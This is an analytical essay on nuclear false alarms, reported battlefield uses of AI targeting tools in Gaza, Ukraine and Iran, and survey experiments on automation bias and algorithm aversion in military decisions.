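The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are closer to automation bias. The missile batteries' software wrongly identified the two aircraft, one British and one American, as missiles. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that excessive trust was only part of the problem. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and the batteries had too little information about other air traffic. Automation bias therefore only partly describes the shootdowns, because the crews had little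 information that could have made them doubt the software's identification.

The Board also noted that designers had built Patriot's largely automatic mode for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of roughly one in 20,000, though the rate per aircraft observed was higher because not every flight came within a battery's range. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a small error rate is enough to kill friendly crews.

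### Sagan's argument and the reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the NORAD alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to argue that such failures are a normal product of complex organisations. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful the staff are, if a system's parts interact in unforeseen ways and one failure quickly sets off the next. Extra safeguards add parts, and so create new ways to fail. Organisations also learn badly from their mistakes, because the people who investigate them have reputations and budgets to protect.

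The declassified records support much of this. The filler messages that carried the false alarm in June 1980 were a safeguard. So was that day's threat assessment conference, which the Pentagon's duty officer called to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it set off standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

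There is also evidence that the military was slow to learn from false alarms. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm but had not received the money. It got a $16 million test facility afterwards. Meanwhile, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data was again taken for real data on two consecutive days. In one case a computer processed a simulated target as a real one, and in the other an operator put a switch in the wrong position. After the June alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone", although he also worried about public criticism.

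The reply to Sagan is that the safeguards worked. Staff caught both errors in March 1980 immediately, and no forces reacted. Brown wrote of the 1979 alarm that the systems "worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater concluded much the same about the events of June 1980, because people correctly judged the false data and prevented any irreversible step. They added that sending crews to their bombers was a sensible precaution and that an attack would have required many more decisions.

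Sagan and the defenders are partly answering different questions. Sagan was right that fixing each fault would not end false alarms. GAO found in 1985 that they "have not stopped", even though NORAD had dealt with known problems. But every one of these alarms ended well short of a launch, as the defenders point out. The two sides disagree about how much confidence that record justifies.

In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD held 147 low-level conferences on possible threats to North America, and none led to a conference with the president. The 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound of about 2 percent on the chance of any one getting that far. But most of these were easy cases, and only four reached the threat assessment stage. Four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 percent, so although the safeguards may have been far better than that, four cases are too few to establish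 it.

### Which alarms we know about

No false alarm of nuclear attack has led to nuclear war, so the list of known false alarms isn't missing any that did. But without such failures for comparison, it is hard to tell which safeguards mattered. If a calm officer was on duty every time, the officer may have prevented a war or may have made no difference.

Late and incomplete disclosure distorts the list further. The public did not learn of an alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. Hart and Goldwater mentioned the October 1979 radar error in a single sentence, and readers did not learn until the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) that Odom had wondered how to spend his "remaining four or five minutes". NORAD also kept no records before June 1980 of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, and its staff could only estimate that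 such errors occurred two or three times a year.

The number of known alarms is therefore a minimum, and the large American share probably reflects greater openness more than worse equipment. Dramatic incidents are also more likely to leak, so the known alarms may be more serious than average. The conference counts are a better basis for estimating rates because they also include routine incidents.

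### Which lessons carry over to machine learning

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any detector, including one that uses AI. Warning systems that use AI would also still need tests kept apart from live operations and independent evidence to check warnings against. AI could make that evidence harder to get. The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught the errors because satellite and radar data reached them without passing through the faulty computer. If a single model merged those data into one assessment and officers no longer received the separate feeds, they would lose the comparison that exposed the false alarms.

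The 1980 false alarm is probably a weaker guide to how quickly officers would catch an AI system's error. The faulty chip produced random 2s that looked wrong almost immediately. A classifier may make mistakes that look like an ordinary attack, and a language model can write a coherent summary of false data. AI errors may also be harder to fix. Engineers in 1980 could replace the chip and change a message format, but a classifier's error may not come from a single faulty part.

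*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists further dangers, including poor training data, unpredictable interactions between AI systems, and the loss of human skills. That loss of skills makes it risky to assume that people will keep catching the system's errors. NORAD's officers evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979 alone, and that practice may be part of why they recognised false ones so quickly. If a filter removed most ambiguous detections, later officers would get less practice and might become worse at judging them.

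McDonnell and colleagues also include deliberate interference by an adversary. None of the false alarms or shootdowns described here involved an enemy feeding false data to the system, so these cases provide almost no evidence about how well officers would detect such interference.

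## Using reports of AI in recent wars

The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran provide examples of armed forces using machine learning against real opponents, which the Cold War false alarms do not, but the records are much poorer. The US Navy published most of its inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown within two months, whereas no military appears to have published anything similar about an AI targeting system. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interviews, company statements and officials' favorable accounts of their own equipment.

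### What to ask of a battlefield report

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the system? | An officer who used it, or an investigator with its logs | An executive who sells it, or an analyst who read about it |
| What did it do? | One specific task, such as finding vehicles in drone video | "AI chose the targets" |
| Who decided? | A particular officer, with a known amount of time and the power to refuse | "A human was in the loop" |
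| What is the error rate measured against? | Facts that someone established without using the system | The army's own earlier labels |
| What would have happened without it? | People doing the same task under the same orders | An earlier war under different orders |

Few reports have a strong answer to the last question. It also helps to count the separate sources, because ten articles may all depend on the same three officials.

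### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) describes Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. *"Lavender"* (2024) describes a system that rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

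The six intelligence officers behind the Lavender article were well placed to know how AI was used, because all had served in the war and had been directly involved in using it to find people to kill. But they were anonymous and were interviewed by one journalist, Abraham, and officers troubled by what they did are probably more willing to talk than others. The *Guardian* published their accounts the same day using material Abraham had shared, so its article is not independent confirmation.

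According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its use about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found it to be 90 percent accurate. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

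The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Its denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in February 2023. In that lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said the unit had used it in the 2021 Gaza conflict and that people still made the decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that Israel had such a tool, but not that officers used it as Abraham's sources describe.

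The 90 percent figure may be unreliable for two reasons. The checkers apparently compared Lavender's output with the army's own intelligence, which could contain the same mistakes. The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the threshold, and a result measured at a strict threshold may not hold at a looser one, where more of the names are doubtful. Sample size is a smaller concern. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error from chance would be only about 3 percentage points.

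It is even harder to say what would have happened without the software. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in 2021. He was comparing peacetime with war, when the army would have assigned more people to finding targets anyway. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order on the first day of the 2023 war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. People set that limit about two weeks before the army reportedly approved Lavender.

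The Israeli military has confirmed that Gospel helped it produce targets quickly and that Lavender exists. The claims about the number of names, the accuracy check and the 20-second reviews come from unnamed officers. The claim that AI increased civilian deaths is a plausible inference, because a longer list allows more strikes, but the rules on civilian harm changed at the same time. Human Rights Watch reviewed the tools in 2024 using published material and interviews, and no later inquiry appears to have had access to the systems' logs.

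### Ukraine: analysis, command and drone guidance

"AI in Ukraine" covers at least two kinds of software. One kind helps staff find targets and follow the battle. Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map, and its defence ministry has said that a program called Avengers detects 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. Ukraine's use of these systems is well established, but how well they work is less clear. The weekly total could include decoys and repeat sightings of the same tank, and the ministry gave no error rate.

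Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said in 2023 that the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Karp could know this, but his company sells the software, and "responsible for" could mean anything from displaying a map to recommending a strike.

The other kind of software steers a drone. Usually, a pilot selects a target on a screen and the software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. That would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from 5–10 to fewer than two.

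This is better evidence than most battlefield claims because it includes a comparison and drone video often shows whether a drone hit. But nobody assigned the guidance software to pilots at random, so better crews or weaker jamming could explain some of the gain. A "hit" also shows only that the drone reached the target the pilot selected. It doesn't show that the pilot selected the right target, which is the issue in nuclear decisions.

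On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases that held nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that AI guided some of the drones after they lost their signal, and claimed that the attack hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are safe, because it is a single case and the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched.

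### A thousand targets in a day

Palantir's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system that combines imagery and intelligence for military staff. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day.

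According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists within minutes of a strike. The article describes what the software can do but does not establish what it did for any given target. Officials described a more modest role to The New York Times (2026), saying that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

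The figure of 1,000 is good evidence of speed, but some of that speed may have little to do with AI. Militaries prepare target lists long before a war, and at least one of the first day's targets came from an old database entry. What counted as one target is also unclear. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes at least seven explosions along about 325 metres at one site, which could count as one target or seven.

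The total number of targets does not show how many were valid. If 1 percent are mistakes, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. If the software only helps a force get through a fixed list sooner, the total number of mistakes stays the same, but there is less time to learn from one mistake before making the next. One known error in the first thousand targets would show only that the error rate for those targets was at least 0.1 percent, unless somebody had checked the rest.

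We also can't tell from the total whether striking the targets was a good decision. In March the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI was helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The outcome of the war does not prove that the AI gave bad advice, because it was used to find targets, not to assess whether hitting them would achieve anything.

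### What caused the Minab strike

On the first day, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, the higher figure coming from Iranian state media. Most of the dead were children. Satellite images, verified video and preliminary American findings point to an American strike. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the school had a website.

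The best-supported explanation for the strike is outdated intelligence. People briefed on the American military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target, and that Central Command, which ran the war, used that outdated information to create the strike coordinates. A CNN report carried by KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gives the same account, but its two sources were describing the same inquiry, so it is weaker corroboration than a second investigation would be. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

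A second explanation is that commanders ignored warnings. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared in the target-development platform. This fits with the first explanation, since the warnings were about old data.

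The third explanation, over-reliance on AI, has the least support. O'Connor notes that press reports citing American officials include it among the causes. But officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officers quoted in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) agreed. None of these accounts describes an officer wrongly accepting an AI output. If the alerts worked as CNN's sources described, the commanders' mistake was partly that they ignored a correct computer warning, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias.

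AI could still have contributed indirectly, by making it possible to approve targets faster than staff could recheck them. To test this, investigators would need the approval times, the alerts on each screen, and a record of whether Maven or Claude had ranked the building. They would also need to compare Minab with errors made without AI. In 1999, without any such software, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data based partly on old maps. The error at Minab could have happened the same way. Better software might have prevented it by linking the 2019 note to the target database or finding the school's website.

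The companies' statements don't settle what role AI had in the strike. *Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true, but Palantir has an interest in denying fault, and software can work as designed and still let a commander click past a warning. *The Next Web* reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His statement is evidence only that a developer may know little about how the military uses its model. Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a repost from the Russian state outlet RT, nevertheless presents the use of AI in the strike as a fact.

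The most formal public inquiry so far is by a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It found "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and not collateral damage. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". That wording could suggest that the attackers knew it was a school, but the mission found recklessness.

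The mission's account also differs from the American leaks. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaks describe an old label on a building. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different failures. Washington rejected the UN report without publishing its own. The military's investigator reportedly submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, and it does not appear to have done so since.

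This leaves AI's role in the strike unknown. In March, Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

### From a target list to a nuclear decision

In both conventional targeting and nuclear command, people under time pressure rely on information they did not collect and may not be able to check. The commanders at Minab had more freedom than a president facing incoming missiles would, because the United States chose when to start the war and could have checked its target list beforehand. If officers skip checks even when they set the timetable, they might also skip them under attack.

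The differences matter just as much, and they do not all make nuclear command safer.

- Frequency. Officers in Iran approved thousands of strikes, and repetition encourages routine approval. Serious nuclear warnings are rare, so officers are less likely to approve them out of habit, but they also get less practice with real ones.
- Feedback. A strike leaves wreckage that analysts can study. Even so, Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the usual full intelligence review of Minab. A warning system's feedback comes mostly from false alarms and test launches.
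- Authority. Military officers approve most conventional targets. A president deciding on a nuclear strike has more reason to hesitate, but probably far less experience with the software than a targeting officer has.
- Checks. Officers check a nuclear warning in several stages, but several agencies were also supposed to verify the Minab target, and none of them stopped the strike. Checks help less when each office assumes that another has done the work.

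Approving without checking would also be right far less often in nuclear warning than in targeting. If 98 of every 100 proposed targets are valid, an officer who approves them all without looking will be right 98 percent of the time. Almost every nuclear alarm so far has been false, so an officer who believed them all would nearly always be wrong. A rate of quick approvals measured in Gaza or Iran therefore can't simply be used in a model of nuclear warning. The danger would be that officers carry the habit of quick approval into nuclear warning, for example if a commander who had come to trust Maven in one job expected a warning filter to be as reliable in the next.

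The Minab strike is more relevant to nuclear strike planning than to early warning. Nuclear planners also work from target databases, and tools that generate new strike options during a crisis would draw on them. An out-of-date entry could end up in a polished list of options, and the president would have little chance of noticing. The strike shows that this kind of error can get past several agencies in a large modern military, but not how often that would happen in nuclear planning, where staff may have years to check an existing plan.

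Fast conventional targeting could also lead to nuclear use even if nuclear command involved no AI. The first day's strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A nuclear-armed state that lost its leader and hundreds of military sites in a day might conclude that its nuclear forces were next. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show how a nuclear-armed state would respond.

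## Testing people's responses with surveys and decision tasks

Reports from Gaza and Iran rarely show what officers would have done without the software. An experiment can, because the researcher decides who gets it. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. In a decision task, participants also make judgments that can be right or wrong, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile.

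### What random assignment does

If an air force offers a warning filter to any officer who wants it, those who take it may report more false alarms than their colleagues because of the filter, or because they were more trusting to begin with. If the air force instead assigns the filter by coin toss, the two groups will on average be alike in trust, training and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Only the filter or luck could then explain a difference between them.

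Statistics can estimate how large a gap between two groups' averages is likely to arise by chance. Suppose two groups of 400 people each answer a different version of a survey that asks them to estimate a probability, and the standard deviation of the answers in each group is 25 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the averages is 25 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.8 points. If the two versions had the same effect, a gap of more than about 3.5 points would occur only one time in 20.

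Researchers can also show both versions to everyone. People who give a high estimate once tend to do so again, so much of the variation between people cancels out. If *σ* is the standard deviation, *ρ* the correlation between a person's two answers and *n* the number of people, the standard error is *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.7, 117 people who answer twice give about the same precision as 800 people who answer once. But participants can see what changed between the versions, and may answer to please the researchers or to look consistent.

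### Automated threats and an invasion of Estonia

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; preprint 2025) tested the claim that automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

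The researchers ran the experiment on 800 British adults in September 2023. In February 2024 they repeated it on about 1,060 more, without the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. That October, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read the milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, each saw both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults, strong wording | About 1,060 adults, milder wording | 117 MPs, milder wording |
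|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the red line | Up 12.3 points | Up, significant | 39.1 against 38.5 percent, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Down: 20 percent strongly opposed, against 10.9 percent | Down, not significant | Down 0.18 on a seven-point scale, significant |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up 13 points | Up, significant | 28.2 against 26.3 percent, not significant |

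The results varied by group and by question. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to MPs. It made both MPs and the 800 adults slightly less willing to defy Russia, but had no clear effect on willingness in the larger public sample. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for policy readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the 800-person experiment clearly supports both claims.

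Other results from the same MPs suggest that their small number does not explain the missing effect on credibility. The preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz also reports the MPs' answers to a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit threat under Putin's own control raised their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by a statistically significant 3.6 points. Making the threat explicit therefore mattered more to the MPs than automating it, and the design could detect effects far smaller than 12 points.

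The effect on MPs' willingness to act is less secure than it looks. The share of MPs who supported crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower, and support was 0.18 points lower on a seven-point scale. The first figure sounds much larger, but both describe the same answers. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if automation had no effect, was about 0.02 for the share and 0.04 for the scale. A cautious researcher testing three outcomes would divide the usual 0.05 threshold by three, giving 0.017. The scale result would fail that test, and the share result would be borderline.

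Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down even if they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. They may have felt less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or they may have thought automation would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The wording could explain part of the 12-point effect. The automated version includes an extra public announcement by Putin and an explicit statement that the system will launch if it detects an attack. A respondent who believed every word should have put the chance of nuclear use close to 100 percent, so the experiment may partly have measured how literally people took the text. This is less of a concern because the effect on credibility persisted with the milder wording.

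Among the 800 adults, automating the threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to do both. They point out that opinions had little room to shift further under either kind of nuclear threat. Support for disarmament, for example, was already low. The result is still weak evidence against the common prediction that automation itself would drive rivals to arm.

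### Cadets and the public

Most other experiments test whether people trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). In an important early study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. They found that people who knew least about AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

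In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in training.

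In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often wrong advice led people to switch, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

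They suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference. That may be right, but only the advice was randomly assigned, not whether someone was a West Point cadet. The cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, about the same as guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so skill may explain some of the difference. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, while the public took it in the year of its release.

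The source of the advice made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 percent with a human analyst, and the figures for the public were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was significant, so the automation bias reported in the experiment may be mostly a general willingness to take advice. Claims about testing had a much larger effect on cadets, who switched 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Relying more on a tested source is sensible if the label is accurate, but here the "tested" source was wrong as often as the untested one. A misleading label on a real system could therefore fool trained officers too.

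The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But they count anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the size of the totals suggests that these include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. In the public sample, 702 people had five easy rounds each, and about 45 percent of rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed.

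If half of that advice was correct, as the design implies, the public "rejected" correct advice about 90 percent of the time. A figure that high is plausible only if it includes people who were right at first and saw no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is reasonable evidence that cadets follow bad advice less often than young civilians do, but it shows little about how often either group distrusts good advice.

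### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to a real military system. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

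*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, but giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky does not say how large the difference was, so his account supports a conclusion about its direction but not about how much it would matter in practice.

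The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project before its results, asks whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations. The experiment could plausibly have produced either result, so it tests the popular assumption that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends.

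Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias. But people can trust software less than they trust a human analyst and still trust it too much. Suppose that only half of the proposed strikes deserve approval, and that officers approve 80 percent of those from analysts and 70 percent of those from the software. The officers trust the software less than they trust the analysts, but they still approve far too many of its targets. To measure automation bias directly, researchers have to plant errors that participants could catch.

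That distinction also helps reconcile the study with the accounts of the officers who described approving each of Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. Officers could prefer human intelligence when they have a choice and still approve the machine's list quickly when commanders demand hundreds of decisions a day. A commenter on Schneier on Security suggested another possible explanation, that people behave more carefully when they know researchers are studying them.

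The evidence on explanations is encouraging but raises a similar problem. Extra detail made participants more willing to rely on the software and, according to the abstract, promoted more thoughtful evaluation. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't by itself show good judgement. An explanation is useful only if it raises approval of valid targets more than approval of mistaken ones, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could do harm.

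### A false alarm from North Korea

Unlike these trust experiments, an undergraduate thesis involved nuclear warning. It put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant had a minute and 45 seconds for each of five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch, and decided whether to strike first.

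The experiment had three groups. One had no AI. The second saw risk assessments, supposedly from a language model trained on military data, that gave reasonable warnings in the first four crises. The third saw similar assessments, but one of the first four contained an obviously excessive prediction. After each crisis, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI estimated a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had been reliable, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen it fail.

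The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44. With groups this small, the true increase from a reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but "more than three times as many launches" is too precise to apply to any other setting.

The biggest weakness is that no participants were advised by a human for comparison. A confident human analyst with four good predictions might have persuaded just as many people, in which case people would be deferring to a good record, not to machines. Participants also saw all the indicators behind the AI's assessment, so the AI gave them no extra facts. A real warning system may have data that its operator has not seen, which would make deferring to it more reasonable and its errors harder to catch.

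Letting people see the AI fail seems to have removed the bias, and military trainers could easily copy the method. But the final crisis was a false alarm, so anyone who ignored the AI would have done well. The people who had seen it fail may have judged its advice more carefully, or they may have started ignoring it. Adding a crisis in which the AI's warning was correct would show which of these happened.

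### Why the results differ

Taken at face value, the cadets showed little automation bias, the Israeli personnel showed aversion, and the people in the North Korean scenario showed a large bias. Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made them harder to sway. The thesis participants saw the AI's assessment before deciding, and had already watched it succeed four times. The Israeli study compared software with human intelligence, while the thesis compared software with no advice.

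These differences suggest that procedure could matter as much as personality. Officers may catch more of the software's errors if they record their own reading of the sensors before they see its reading. The experiments cannot confirm this, since none of them randomly varied whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgment.

### Can the public stand in for leaders?

One objection to the public experiments is that British adults recruited online will never decide how to answer a nuclear threat. Researchers often reply by citing a 2022 study by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, which gathered 162 treatment effects from experiments run on both elites and the public. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, more than 98 percent of the effects did not differ in direction between the two groups, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size.

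"Did not differ" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which does not show that there was no difference. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirmed in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of the 162 gaps, or 12 percent, were significant after a correction for the number of tests. When they removed 23 effects that they judged irrelevant, such as placebos, and combined similar ones, the share rose to 23 percent.

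More seriously, they found that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public. If a treatment affects nobody, leaders and the public will appear to respond alike. Among those 28, 43 percent of the gaps between elites and the public were significant. That percentage is probably too high, because selecting treatments with a significant public effect favours cases in which chance exaggerated the public's response. Small elite samples, however, lower the percentage by hiding real gaps. Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's result holds up under many checks, but that researchers need more experiments with effective treatments before they can rely on it.

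Nuclear questions may be an exception. Schwartz and Horowitz cite several studies that found fairly large gaps between elites and the public in their basic support for using nuclear weapons. But these gaps do not prove that the two groups would respond differently to AI advice. If 40 percent of the public and 10 percent of officials would support a strike without AI advice, the advice could still raise both figures by five points.

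Their own experiments compare the public and MPs more directly. With the same milder wording, automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to MPs. This is some evidence that elites respond differently, though only the MPs saw both versions. Researchers also cannot simply scale down the public result to predict how leaders would respond, because the MPs showed a clear drop in willingness to cross the red line and the larger public sample did not.

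MPs are an imperfect substitute too. Few are nuclear experts, and a prime minister would have advice that the scenario left out. Surveys of the public are relevant to a crisis that lasts for days, because public opinion may influence leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. This reason for surveying the public does not apply to early warning, where an officer with ten minutes to assess an alert has no time to find out what the public thinks.

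### No stakes and no working system

Mistakes in a survey have no real consequences. The West Point cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not they got the aircraft right. Real responsibility might make people check a machine's output more carefully, though stress might have the opposite effect. The Israeli study found more aversion when collateral damage was high, which suggests that people are more cautious when the stakes are higher. But the damage was imaginary, and the participants could not be blamed for it.

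Most of these experiments also used advice that was only labelled as coming from an AI. Kahn and colleagues randomised whether the advice was right, and the thesis manipulated the supposed model's output. This lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but participants formed their opinion of the "AI" in a few minutes, while a warning officer might use the same filter for years. Long experience could build false confidence if the filter rarely fails, or teach the officer to recognise its typical mistakes.

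Giving participants only a description of the AI is less of a problem in the Estonian scenario, because British leaders would never operate a Russian launch system and would know about it only from announcements and intelligence. But the scenario is unrealistic because intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on, whereas a real government would have to decide whether to believe Putin. The experiment therefore probably shows the effect of a threat whose automation is unusually easy to believe, and a bluff might have much less effect.

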